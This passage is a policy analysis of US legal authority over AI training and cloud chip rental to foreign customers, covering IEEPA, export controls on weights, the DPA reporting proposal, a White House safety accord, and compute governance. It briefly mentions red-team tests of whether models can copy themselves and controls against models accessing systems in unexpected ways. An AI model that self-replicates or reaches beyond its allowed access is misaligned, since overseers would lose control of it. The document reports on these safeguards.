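The 2021 comments could not address the training-run reports because the department added them later. Two law firms criticized that part of the proposal. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* warned that the definition of a reportable model could cover every sufficiently large model. Wilson Sonsini's *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order Issued* shared this concern and also said that the proposal would burden smaller companies, because the department counted proxy services and domain name resolution as IaaS. These services perform a set task, such as finding a website's address, and customers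 cannot use them to train a model.

The criticism of the definition is fair, since almost any capable general-purpose model could help someone write a fraudulent email or find a software flaw. But the burden would depend on the threshold. Few customers would reach a threshold of 10^26 operations, and their providers would probably know them well.

### What survived the repeal of Executive Order 14110

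The comment period closed on April 29, 2024. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, but left his own order from 2021 in place. The repeal removed the explicit basis for two of the proposal's four main parts:

| Part of the proposal | Order behind it | Position after the repeal |
|---|---|---|
| Verifying foreign customers | 13984 | Still has its basis |
| Making foreign resellers verify their customers | 14110 | Lost its explicit basis |
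| Reporting large training runs | 14110 | Lost its explicit basis |
| Cutting off customers or countries | 13984 | Still has its basis |

The Commerce Department might be able to keep part of the reseller requirement. Executive Order 13984 calls for procedures to verify "any foreign person acting as a lessee or sub-lessee", and a reseller's customer is arguably a sub-lessee. The training-run reports would be harder to justify because that order does not mention AI. A president could restore both requirements with a new order, since the repeal did not change IEEPA.

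In 2025 Congress received another executive order based on the same emergency as the 2021 order. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Taking Additional Steps with Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* reproduces the order, and its title describes the emergency as amended by Executive Order 13984.

In late 2026, lawyers advising data centers did not treat customer identification as a settled federal requirement. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026) recommends that operators check who their tenants and cloud customers are and what they will use the service for, but it presents these checks as part of export-control compliance. The other federal requirements it highlights are reviews of foreign investment and a Justice Department program that restricts foreign adversaries' access to sensitive data. Neither is designed for a Chinese company that rents chips, owns no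 part of the data center and brings its own data. The Cloud Security Act, a bill in Congress, would let providers voluntarily report suspicious customers.

### The limits of IEEPA

IEEPA gives the president more control over services than the Export Control Reform Act does. IEEPA covers transactions in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest, and a contract to rent chips to the Hangzhou company easily qualifies. It also lets the president require records and reports about such transactions, which gives the customer-identification proposal a firm legal basis.

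The president can use these powers only during a declared emergency, over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The president must renew the emergency every year and can use the powers only against the threat it covers. The 2015 emergency covers cyberattacks, so it supports identity checks that help investigators find hackers. It would be a poor basis for banning Chinese companies from renting chips out of concern that their AI models might become too capable. The president would probably have to declare a new emergency to justify that ban, or show that the models would help carry out cyberattacks.

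IEEPA also requires a foreign interest, so the president cannot use it to regulate one American company renting chips to another if no foreigner has a stake in the deal. The law is less clear for a Chinese company's Delaware subsidiary. Executive Order 13984 treats the subsidiary as a US person because of where it is incorporated, but the parent's interest in its contracts could allow a new order under IEEPA to cover them.

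IEEPA also does not let the president regulate, even indirectly, the import or export of "informational materials" such as publications, films and photographs, except for some material that other laws control. In 2020 two federal judges relied partly on this exemption to block Commerce Department restrictions on TikTok. The department had argued that it was regulating business services, including internet hosting, not the videos people shared.

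A cloud customer could make a similar argument if the department closed an account the customer used to publish news or videos. The argument is weaker for AI training, because processing power is not information. The customer might claim that the trained model it downloads from Virginia is informational material, but courts have not settled whether model weights belong in the same category as a film or a book. Identity checks are less vulnerable to this argument than account closures, because they let the information through.

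In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorize the president to impose tariffs. The ruling has little direct effect on the customer-identification proposal, because a tariff is a tax, while identity checks and bans on dealing with particular foreigners resemble the sanctions that presidents have long imposed under IEEPA. But three of the six justices in the majority also reasoned that Congress must speak clearly before a president can claim a power of such economic importance. A cloud company could cite that reasoning against a ban on all Chinese customers, but it would have trouble persuading a court that identity checks are as economically important as tariffs on most of the country's imports.

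Companies could also challenge a rule under IEEPA more easily than one under the Export Control Reform Act, because IEEPA does not exempt the Commerce Department from ordinary suits under the Administrative Procedure Act. The Remote Access Security Act would let the department avoid both IEEPA's emergency requirement and those suits by placing remote access to chips in the United States under the Export Control Reform Act. However, the Senate version would apply only while the customer was outside the country.

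## Does federal law cover an American company's own training runs?

An American company does not need federal permission to train an AI model in the United States. As of December 2026, it does not appear to have a standing duty to report the training run either. The Export Control Reform Act applies only if controlled technology or the finished model goes to a foreign country or a foreign person.

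The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has twice tried to oversee training more directly. In September 2024 it proposed quarterly reports on large training runs under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law meant to keep American industry able to supply the military. In January 2025 it put an export control on the weights of the most advanced models. BIS does not appear to have finalized the reporting proposal, and it never enforced the control on weights. Six companies have since made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, and some states have passed their own laws.

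### Where the Act affects a company that trains at home

Suppose a company in Texas owns 100,000 H100s and trains a model on them for its American customers. Neither of the Act's two grants of power applies, because nothing goes abroad and ordinary AI training is not one of the activities the Act lists for US persons.

Whatever its model can do, the company would need a license only if it knew that it was supporting someone's weapons program or another listed activity. If it found during testing that the model could help design a nerve agent, the Act would not require it to stop training or to tell BIS.

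The Act does affect which employees can see certain information. If the company also designs its own AI chips, the deemed-export rule may require a license before a Chinese engineer on a work visa sees controlled design files. She could probably still write training code and run it on the company's H100s, because ordinary training code seldom needs a license. The company can usually comply by keeping her off the chip project, without stopping the training run.

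Export controls can also apply after training if the company sends unpublished weights abroad, for example by copying them to a data center in Ireland. Whether it needs a license depends on how BIS classifies the weights, where they are going, who will receive them and how they will be used. A transfer to a company on the Entity List or to a Chinese military-intelligence user could require a license even without a specific control on AI models.

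The Commerce Department can also impose a requirement on one company by letter, as it did for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Such a letter can restrict who receives a model, but the Act gives the department no clear power to forbid the company from training the next one. The letter could still slow training if it covered foreign employees in the United States, because the company would have to keep them away from the weights until it got a license.

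### The January 2025 control on model weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule, required a license to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions for allies and small orders. It also created a classification, 4E091, for the weights of "closed" models, whose developers have not published the weights.

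The control applied to models trained with at least 10^26 operations. The total included later training such as fine-tuning, but not the work of collecting and preparing data. If the Texas company's chips each perform about 10^15 operations a second and achieve 40 percent of that speed, the company would reach the threshold in

10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds,

or about 29 days.

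BIS chose the number of operations because it thought this was a reasonable proxy for a model's performance, and it said it would consider better measures if they appeared. It focused on weights because anyone who has them can more easily remove a model's safeguards. Weights are also easy to copy, so a single theft could put a model permanently in the hands of a terrorist group.

The table shows how the rule would have applied to the Texas company's closed model if BIS had enforced it.

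| What the company does | Position under the rule |
|---|---|
| Trains the model in Texas | No license |
| Gives the weights to another American company in Ohio | No license |
| Lets foreign customers use the model over the internet | No new restriction |
| Copies the weights to its own data center in Brazil | No license if the site meets security conditions |
| Gives the weights to a German company in Germany | No license if the recipient meets security conditions |
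| Gives the weights to a Brazilian company | License, with a presumption of denial |
| Gives the weights to a Chinese company | License, with a presumption of denial |
| Publishes the weights | No license |

The exception for the German company covered recipients headquartered in the United States or 18 allied countries. According to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*, companies could not use it to send weights to a country under a US arms embargo.

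### Open weights

BIS required no license to publish model weights, even though publication makes them available to everyone, including the Chinese military, but it presumed it would refuse a license to transfer unpublished weights to one Brazilian company. Published information is generally outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and BIS also gave policy reasons for not controlling open models. It knew of no open model above the threshold, and it thought the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones. Small companies and safety researchers also relied on open models. BIS concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks "for now".

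Two further exclusions followed from this choice. A company could further train a published model with up to 2 × 10^25 operations (sometimes more) and keep the result closed without the control applying. Closed models less capable than the best open model were also exempt, since nobody would have a reason to steal one when they could download a better one.

The second exclusion would have automatically raised the threshold for control as open models improved. If a developer published the weights of a model about six months behind the frontier, roughly where the Institute for Progress put the best Chinese models in 2026, the control would cover only closed models better than that one, mostly those from the past several months.

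A company could have avoided the control by publishing its model weights. Few leading developers would have published weights to avoid it, because they make money by selling access to models that competitors cannot copy.

### Why the rule controlled exports and not training

BIS based the rule on the Act's authority over exports, reexports and in-country transfers. That authority let BIS control where a model went, and the rule's chip limits would also have affected who could train large models abroad. But that authority gave BIS no similar control over a training run in Texas.

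The rule could even cover more of a foreign developer's activity at home than of an American developer's. BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to weights by treating a data center as a factory and its advanced chips as "major components." If a French company trained a large closed model in France on Nvidia chips, the weights were subject to the EAR. Passing them to another company in France could be an in-country transfer, though the exception for allies would often have made a license unnecessary. But an American company that passed its weights from Texas to Ohio made no transfer under the Act.

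BIS came closest to regulating domestic training through its treatment of foreign staff. The letter E in 4E091 marks weights as "technology", which brings them under the deemed-export rule. Researchers handle weights throughout a training run, so a company with many foreign researchers could have needed licenses to keep working. BIS prevented this by exempting people who worked for companies headquartered in the United States or the 18 allied countries.

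The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) abandoned the rule in May 2025 but left the text in the regulations until November 2026, when it formally repealed the rule and confirmed that it had never enforced it. The repeal removed the special worldwide control on model weights, but BIS's controls on dangerous uses and users still apply to closed models.

### The Defense Production Act proposal

The Defense Production Act (DPA) applies even when nothing crosses a border. It gives the president several powers over American industry, including the power to demand information from companies. President Biden used it in Executive Order 14110, which required developers to share safety test results with the government (CGTN, 2026).

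On January 26, 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning the most powerful models. That September, BIS proposed turning the survey into regular reporting. Its office that studies defense suppliers handled the proposal, rather than its export-licensing staff. The proposal was separate from the plan to make cloud providers report large training runs by foreign customers.

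A company would have to report if it did either of the following, or planned to within six months:

- conduct a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or
- acquire, develop or come to possess a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations a second and network connections faster than 300 gigabits a second.

A cluster would need about 50,500 H100s to pass the second threshold at the chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers, or about 101,000 at its peak speed on 16-bit numbers. The proposal did not specify a bit length, so the Texas company's 100,000 chips could be counted as just below the threshold, using 16-bit numbers, or almost double it, using 8-bit numbers. Either way, BIS would learn of the company if it planned a large enough training run.

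Reporting would work like this:

1. The company emails BIS by the middle of January, April, July or October to list its current and planned activities.
2. BIS sends detailed questions, and the company has 30 days to answer. They cover its training plans, its physical security and cybersecurity, who owns and holds the weights, and the results of "red-team" tests, in which people try to make the model do dangerous things.
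3. If an answer is incomplete, the company has 14 days to correct it. It has seven days to answer requests for clarification, though it can ask for more time.
4. The company keeps reporting every quarter. It can stop after seven quarters in a row with nothing to report.

The test results would cover a model's ability to help with biological weapons, find software vulnerabilities, and copy itself. BIS would treat all the information as confidential. Because companies would also report plans, BIS could learn about a large training run several months before it started.

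The proposal's definition of who had to report was similar to the Act's definition of US persons, so a Chinese company's Delaware subsidiary would have to report its training runs too. BIS thought that no more than 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that new respondents would spend a combined 5,000 hours a year on reports, or about 333 hours each if there were 15. That is a small burden for a developer that owns a cluster of this size.

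However, the proposal did not require a company to get BIS's approval for a training run or give BIS a way to stop one. A company could report that its model had helped testers plan a biological attack and continue training it the same day. The information might lead the government to use some other power.

### Whether a safety report counts as an industrial survey

Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* identifies Executive Order 14110 and the Defense Production Act as the main legal basis for the proposal. The act lets the president require reports and records that are "necessary or appropriate" to carry it out, including information for industry studies of whether American companies can support the national defense.

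BIS argued that makers of military aircraft, surveillance equipment and cybersecurity software increasingly depend on AI. It said the government therefore needed to know how many companies could build powerful models, whether those models were reliable, and whether foreign hackers could sabotage them. BIS added that the defense industry had to prepare for adversaries who used AI to develop weapons.

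Critics of the executive order objected that Congress wrote the DPA to secure supplies in wartime and other emergencies, and that Biden was using it to regulate a new industry. The objection is stronger against rules for how a company builds its models than against a demand for information, because BIS has long used the same power to survey industries in peacetime and the statute does not limit industry studies to declared emergencies.

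Another objection is that a survey ends, whereas these reports would continue for as long as a company trained large models. BIS described them as an "ongoing assessment" of the AI industry. The statute's wording supports ongoing reporting, since the power to require reports and recordkeeping is not obviously limited to a single request.

The content of the questions is harder to defend. Questions about how many large clusters exist and who owns them fit easily within a study of industrial capacity, but whether a commercial chatbot can copy itself to other computers has less to do with supplying the armed forces. BIS could point out that the DPA's definition of national defense includes homeland security, and that the military needs to know how a model behaves before using it. A court might accept this argument for models the military is likely to buy, but if the argument covers every powerful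 model, BIS could use industry studies to collect safety data from almost any important industry.

Some critics, including Omaar (2024) in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, also objected to using computing-power thresholds to decide who must report. The number of operations is a practical trigger because a developer can estimate it before training begins, but it is an imperfect measure of danger. A small model trained on the outputs of a larger one can be very capable, and a specialized biology model may need little computing power. BIS planned a separate survey for models trained mainly on biological sequences, starting at 10^23 operations, and expected to update the other thresholds over time.

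In 2024 BIS said that the 10^26 threshold exceeded the computing used to train all or virtually all models then in use. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about five times the threshold to train Grok 4 in 2025. If the proposal had become a rule, it would soon have covered the leading developers' main training runs.

The comment period closed on October 11, 2024. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, still described the proposal as unfinished that November. BIS does not appear to have issued a final rule before or after President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, so no court had to decide whether the DPA allowed such a rule.

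Trump's revocation removed the instruction to collect the reports but did not change the statute. A president could order them again, or BIS could send AI companies another one-time survey, as long as Congress keeps the necessary part of the DPA in force. Most of the DPA expires unless Congress renews it.

### The White House accord

The Trump administration has relied mainly on agreements with companies. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models before public release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body separate from BIS, was to lead the evaluations.

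An executive order of June 2 led to a voluntary framework for government reviews of frontier models, but the administration did not publish the framework. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and its allies, asked Trump on September 9 to release it. The letter objected to a confidential process that would give the government priority access to AI systems. The secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to tell what companies agreed to or whether the government treats them alike.

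Trump and six companies signed a public accord on September 29. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX made voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports. The accord had no deadlines until the companies met with the administration's AI task force on December 3. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates:

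| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

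The White House says the controls are supposed to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That could matter during training as well as after release, because a developer may let an unreleased model write code or run experiments on the developer's own computers. An auditor who looked only at released products would miss this internal use.

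The companies have promised to hire auditors by December 31, but the accord sets no date for finishing an audit. The January promise on board review is only to "aim" for a meeting. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the accord's terms as an invitation to press ahead and "police yourselves". That summary seems fair for now, since the companies choose their own auditors and their own boards review the results.

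A signatory would not break the law by missing a deadline. It could get into legal trouble for falsely advertising an audit, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, but it could probably withdraw from the accord openly without penalty. The accord also does not bind developers outside its six signatories, such as Microsoft and Amazon.

### State laws and federal bills

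State legislatures have created some binding duties. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026 and covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to a state agency, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework. New York enacted a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. Neither law requires a license to train a model, but both apply to American companies whether or not they export anything.

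The most developed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on July 23, 2026. The bill's coverage would also start at 10^26 operations, though the government could change that threshold by regulation. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes the bill's main requirements.

Large developers would have to publish a framework covering catastrophic risks, the security of their weights, and how they decide whether to deploy a model. They would also have to report safety incidents. The very largest would have to hire independent, government-licensed verifiers to assess them continually. Developers would not need a license to start a training run.

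The bill would authorize an under secretary of commerce for AI security to write the rules, license the verifiers and evaluate incident reports. This appears to be a different official from the under secretary who heads BIS. The authority would not depend on exports or on the DPA's link to defense production, so the government could ask about a commercial model's safety without presenting the question as an industrial survey.

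Senate negotiators were working on a stronger power in September. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that their draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. If the government could block a model only when a company wanted to release it, the company could still train the model and use it internally before then.

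Democrats published two other plans on a single day in October, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. One was a framework for catastrophic AI risks from the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, and the other was a House draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. Lawsuits can compensate victims and make developers more careful, but they usually come after the damage.

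| Proposal | Who would gain power | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | An under secretary of commerce for AI security | Referred to two House committees in July 2026 |
| Senate draft on unsafe models | The federal government, which could block models | Under negotiation in September 2026 |
| Senate Democratic framework | No agency named in the announcement | Published in October 2026 |
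| House liability draft | People harmed by AI, through the courts | Draft published in October 2026 |

Lawmakers also disagree about whether a federal law should replace state ones. An earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and a safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Senate negotiators' draft would also override state laws.

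The White House wants Congress to override state laws without creating new regulators, according to the summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*. The FRONTIER Act could avoid creating a new regulator, since it would place the work inside an existing department. If Congress overrode California's and New York's laws and gave the Commerce Department only weak powers, developers could have fewer binding duties than they do now.

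None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026. The FRONTIER Act was still in committee at last report. If both chambers don't pass it before the present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will expire and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

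## What follows for governing AI through control of computing power?

A government with some control over the company that owns rented chips can monitor those chips and switch them off more easily than chips it has let a rival buy. But it cannot take back a model that the customer has already trained and downloaded. People who favor renting chips to China emphasize that access can be cut off, while opponents emphasize that the trained models cannot be recovered. Both sides have to measure computing power, which is a fairly good indicator of how much a country can do with AI but a poor indicator of whether a particular model is dangerous.

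### Why computing power is a point of control

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) made the best-known case for compute governance in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They compare computing power with the other technical inputs to AI, data and algorithms. Anyone can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost, but two companies cannot use the same computing capacity at the same time. They argue that computing power is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and that very few firms make the chips.

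Large data centers are hard to hide, and one estimate in the paper put the number with a capacity above 100 megawatts at only about 140 in 2023. But a satellite photograph of a building in Johor does not show who is using the chips inside. Governments can identify the user from the owner's name if a company runs the data center for its own use, but if it rents the chips out, they can do so only from its records. Rental therefore makes governments more dependent on providers.

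Whoever holds a chip can exclude others from using it, and Sastry and colleagues apply this to rented chips as well as owned ones. Rental makes exclusion easier in one respect, since a provider can close an account in minutes, while the US government has no ordinary way to switch off an H200 in Shenzhen. But only the provider can close the account, so if the provider is Japanese, the US government needs its cooperation or some legal authority over its chips.

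Officials can also count chips and look up their speed. Providers that rent out chips record how long each customer has them, because they bill by time, while dealers that sell chips have no such record. A provider that rents out 1,000 H100s for 90 days knows that the customer used at most 2.16 million chip-hours from those chips. That total is incomplete if the customer also rents elsewhere.

The supply chain is most concentrated at the top, where TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips with lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Large firms also dominate cloud computing, but smaller providers such as Nscale and Datasection have won big Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses this difference in the November 2026 rule, which controls many providers through the chips they all have to get from a few suppliers.

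### Is it better to rent chips to China than to sell them?

RAND's *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025) responded to a deal in which Nvidia would pay the US government 15 percent of its revenue from selling H20 chips to China. It argues that the United States permanently loses control of a chip once it is sold, whereas a provider can cut off a rental customer if relations worsen or the customer turns out to work for the Chinese military. American cloud companies also earn rent, on top of what Nvidia earns from selling them the chips. Each rental renewal is also a chance to negotiate, while buyers replace their chips only every three to four years.

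The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* supports part of this argument, warning that the conditions on H200 sales are hard to audit once the chips are in China. An article on the website Just Security adds that selling chips will not keep China dependent on American technology for long, partly because Huawei is working to make Nvidia's programming software run on other chips. The article argues that cloud rental offers more lasting leverage.

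Rental may also help American intelligence agencies learn about Chinese AI developers. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, notes that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect information from US cloud providers about foreigners abroad. But Tan also thinks that Chinese companies probably prefer data centers in third countries because they know about this power. Agencies would learn the least from rentals by foreign providers such as Nscale and Datasection.

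Opponents reply, like the sponsors of the Remote Access Security Act (RASA), that the customer gets the same computing power whether it rents chips or buys them. Their best evidence is how much Chinese developers rely on American hardware. According to AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US*, Chinese developers used American hardware to train 100 of their 103 models in 2024, though that figure includes models trained on chips they owned. IAPS calculates that rental could raise China's supply of advanced computing power by at least 60 percent in 2026.

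Even a modest rental of chips can be useful. Tan describes INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia, and says the company would need orders of magnitude more chips to train a new frontier model. That is roughly right for the largest models, but if the chips were comparable to B200s, they could have repeated the training of DeepSeek's V3 in about three weeks.

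The off switch is also weaker for training than RAND suggests. Developers save copies of a model during training and can download them, so a developer that loses access on day 60 of a 90-day run still has two months of work. The switch matters more to a company that runs a chatbot on rented chips and needs them every day, but many Chinese companies reportedly train their models abroad and run them at home.

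Renewals may give the US government less leverage than they seem to, because Chinese customers have reserved capacity in Southeast Asia for five to seven years, longer than the three to four years RAND gives for replacing purchased chips. And because the provider negotiates the renewal, the government gains leverage only if it can affect the outcome.

Some people accept that renting computing power helps China but would keep restrictions in reserve. Tan reports that they argue Washington can use this leverage only once. If it acted too early, China would speed up its own chip production, and the United States would have no similar threat left for a more dangerous moment. China could also retaliate. When the United States extended export controls to subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths. China also makes 93 percent of the world's magnets,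 which American weapons makers need.

The risk of retaliation is serious, but "only once" is an exaggeration, because BIS can approve some rentals, refuse others and change its policy later. Waiting would also weaken the threat as China's own chips improve.

### Licensed access

Several proposals fall between open rental and a ban. Tan suggests strict identity checks on companies on the Entity List and their affiliates, with an audit when a customer rents more than a set amount of computing power. BIS would examine license applications only for clusters large enough to train frontier models. Most customers would avoid license review, and BIS, a small agency, could concentrate on the largest deals. However, a customer might evade these controls by hiding its ownership or dividing its work among providers.

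*The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) proposes changing the goal of export controls from keeping China's chips a generation behind to keeping America's total computing power ahead. Under that goal, it would make sense to count rented and purchased chips together. Washington could allow more rentals if it approved fewer sales, and it would then have a better record of how customers used the chips.

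The November rule already permits licensed access, because BIS reviews most applications case by case. BIS could gain the kind of leverage RAND wants by issuing licenses that expire after a year. A provider with a five-year contract would then have to show every year that its customer was complying. Providers would dislike the uncertainty and might charge Chinese customers more or ask for a larger share of the rent upfront.

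### What a provider can see

Cloud companies usually cannot read their customers' code or data, but they keep many other records. The table is based on *Governing Through the Cloud*, a 2024 paper on the role providers could play in AI regulation.

| Record | Does the provider have it? | What it can reveal | Can the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, payment details and IP addresses | Yes | Who the customer is | Much of it |
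| Type and number of chips, and hours rented | Yes, for billing | The most computing the customer could have done | Hardly at all |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Whether the work looks like training | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Activity of individual chips and their memory | Some providers do | The same, in more detail | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
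| Code, data and training settings | Usually not | What the model is for | Depends on how the provider checks |

According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), cloud providers can probably tell large-scale training from running a finished model. In a big training run, thousands of chips work fairly steadily, exchange data with each other in regular patterns and send little over the internet. A chatbot service receives requests from users all day, and its load rises and falls with demand.

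*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cautions against relying on the precision of the arithmetic to tell whether chips are training a model or running one, since developers now use low-precision numbers for both. A more direct sign of training is that the chips keep changing the model's weights in memory. The paper estimated that a way to monitor this was less than three years away.

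Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested how well software could identify training from basic chip readings such as power, temperature and memory use. Their software was 98.2 percent accurate. When they disguised the work and used types of work the software had not seen before, accuracy on the hardest cases fell to between 43 and 87 percent.

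Even highly accurate software can raise many false alarms. The software wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the jobs that were not training. If 20 of a provider's 1,000 jobs were training runs, it would flag nearly all 20 but also about 30 other jobs, so most of its alarms would be wrong. A provider could use the results to decide which customers to question, but it should not cut anyone off on that evidence alone.

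These readings come from equipment that the provider controls, which is a problem if the provider is helping a customer hide. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tries to solve this with a power meter outside the operator's control. Training alternates between computing and exchanging results about once a second, which gives the building's power use a rhythm. On simulated data, the method detected at least 96 percent of training runs that nobody had tried to hide. Over a full day, it still detected at least 87 percent of runs that used the best disguise tested, which required roughly two to four times as much computing to train an equally good model.

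The result is promising because a meter on a power cable reveals nothing about a customer's code. But Kimpson and colleagues have not tried the method on a real data center, and other computing work with a similar pattern of power use can set off the detector. Installing and guarding the meter would also require the consent of the data center's owner or the host government.

The November rule covers both training and running AI models, so it mostly avoids the problem of telling them apart. A provider has to know how much computing power it supplies and who receives it. Its billing records are good evidence of the amount. Identifying the recipient is harder, and *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests borrowing the more thorough checks that banks make on high-risk clients, which can include commissioning reports on who really owns a company. These checks would be affordable for the few customers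 who rent thousands of chips.

The rule's exemption for commercial recommender systems is harder to check, because power readings would probably not distinguish a shopping recommender from a chatbot. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a possible solution, in which a secure part of the chip checks facts about the computation without exposing the model or its data. Until providers can do this reliably, they will depend largely on what customers tell them.

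### Is capacity a good proxy for danger?

Governments use two kinds of threshold. California's law and the proposed federal reporting rules set a threshold for the number of operations used to train a model, usually 10^26. The November rule sets one for a data center's capacity.

The number of operations used in training became a common measure because, as *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) explains, developers could predict fairly well how much more training would improve a model. But the relationship between operations and ability keeps changing, for at least three reasons.

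One is that developers find more efficient methods. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. In 90 days, a customer at the November rule's threshold can do only about 1/200 of the computing that went into Grok 4. At the slowest estimated rate of progress, that customer could train a model as good as Grok 4 in 90 days after about five years. At the fastest rate, the customer could do so after about 16 months. BIS would have to keep lowering the threshold to hold customers to the same level of ability.

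Developers can also build on an existing model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes distillation as a way to get comparable abilities with much less computing. It adds that fine-tuning, or further training for a particular purpose, typically takes less than 1 percent of the computing used for the original training. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, 1 percent is 10^24, which a customer at the November threshold could complete in about 39 days. A published model fine-tuned to help design weapons could be dangerous even if the fine-tuning came nowhere near either kind of threshold.

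The third reason is that a model can give better answers if it uses more computing to produce them, for example by reasoning at length or making many attempts. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) estimates that using 100 to 1,000 times as much computing per answer can make up for training with about one-hundredth of the computing. A model trained with 10^24 operations might then match one trained with 10^26.

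This is expensive for a popular service. If an ordinary answer costs one cent and the improved answer costs $1 to $10, a chatbot answering a million questions a day would spend $1 million to $10 million a day on improved answers. The extra cost might not matter to someone with a few valuable questions, such as how to break into a particular network.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this could break the approach of regulating models by the number of operations used to train them, though it notes that an older model may stop improving long before it has used 100,000 times as much computing. One remedy it considers is a lower threshold, such as 10^24 operations, for models trained to benefit from long reasoning. That would cover more of the dangerous models, but also many harmless ones.

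The November rule handles this better than a training threshold does, because capacity that a customer spends on long reasoning still counts toward the limit. However, Barnett writes that developers may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model that can then run on a few. If one copy needs eight H100s, a customer could run 94 copies and remain under the November threshold. Capacity limits would therefore do little to contain a dangerous model after someone had stolen or published it.

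Companies also design around thresholds. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* recounts that BIS's 2022 chip controls put too much weight on how fast chips exchange data with each other, a speed that manufacturers could understate or make adjustable after the sale. BIS also underestimated how far developers could get with large numbers of weaker chips.

*Beyond Training* (2026) concludes that training thresholds are still useful for finding models that deserve a closer look, but cannot govern what happens after training. That seems right, and it suggests using a threshold to trigger tests and customer checks without treating everything below it as safe. Total computing capacity is a better measure for export policy. If the aim is to limit how much a rival country can do with AI overall, the quantity of computing power matters even when no single model is dangerous.

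### Foreign customers and domestic safety

Authority over foreign access would not let the government regulate the safety of American models. The November rule and RASA both target customers with foreign ties, so neither would let BIS inspect or stop an American developer's training run in Texas, no matter how dangerous the model was.

Export officials and safety officials also have different concerns. Export officials consider who is getting the computing power and whether that harms American interests, while safety officials consider what the model can do, how the developer tested it and who might steal it. A German company that is careless about safety could easily pass an export review and fail a safety review.

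BIS and a safety agency could still use many of the same records. A provider's log of customers, chips and hours can help BIS find a hidden Chinese tenant and help a safety agency check whether an American developer reported a large training run. Barnett's paper describes an international agreement that would ban training above a set number of operations and gather large groups of chips into monitored data centers. It argues that governments that only wanted to slow AI development or require certain safety methods would need much the same monitoring if they wanted a high degree of certainty.

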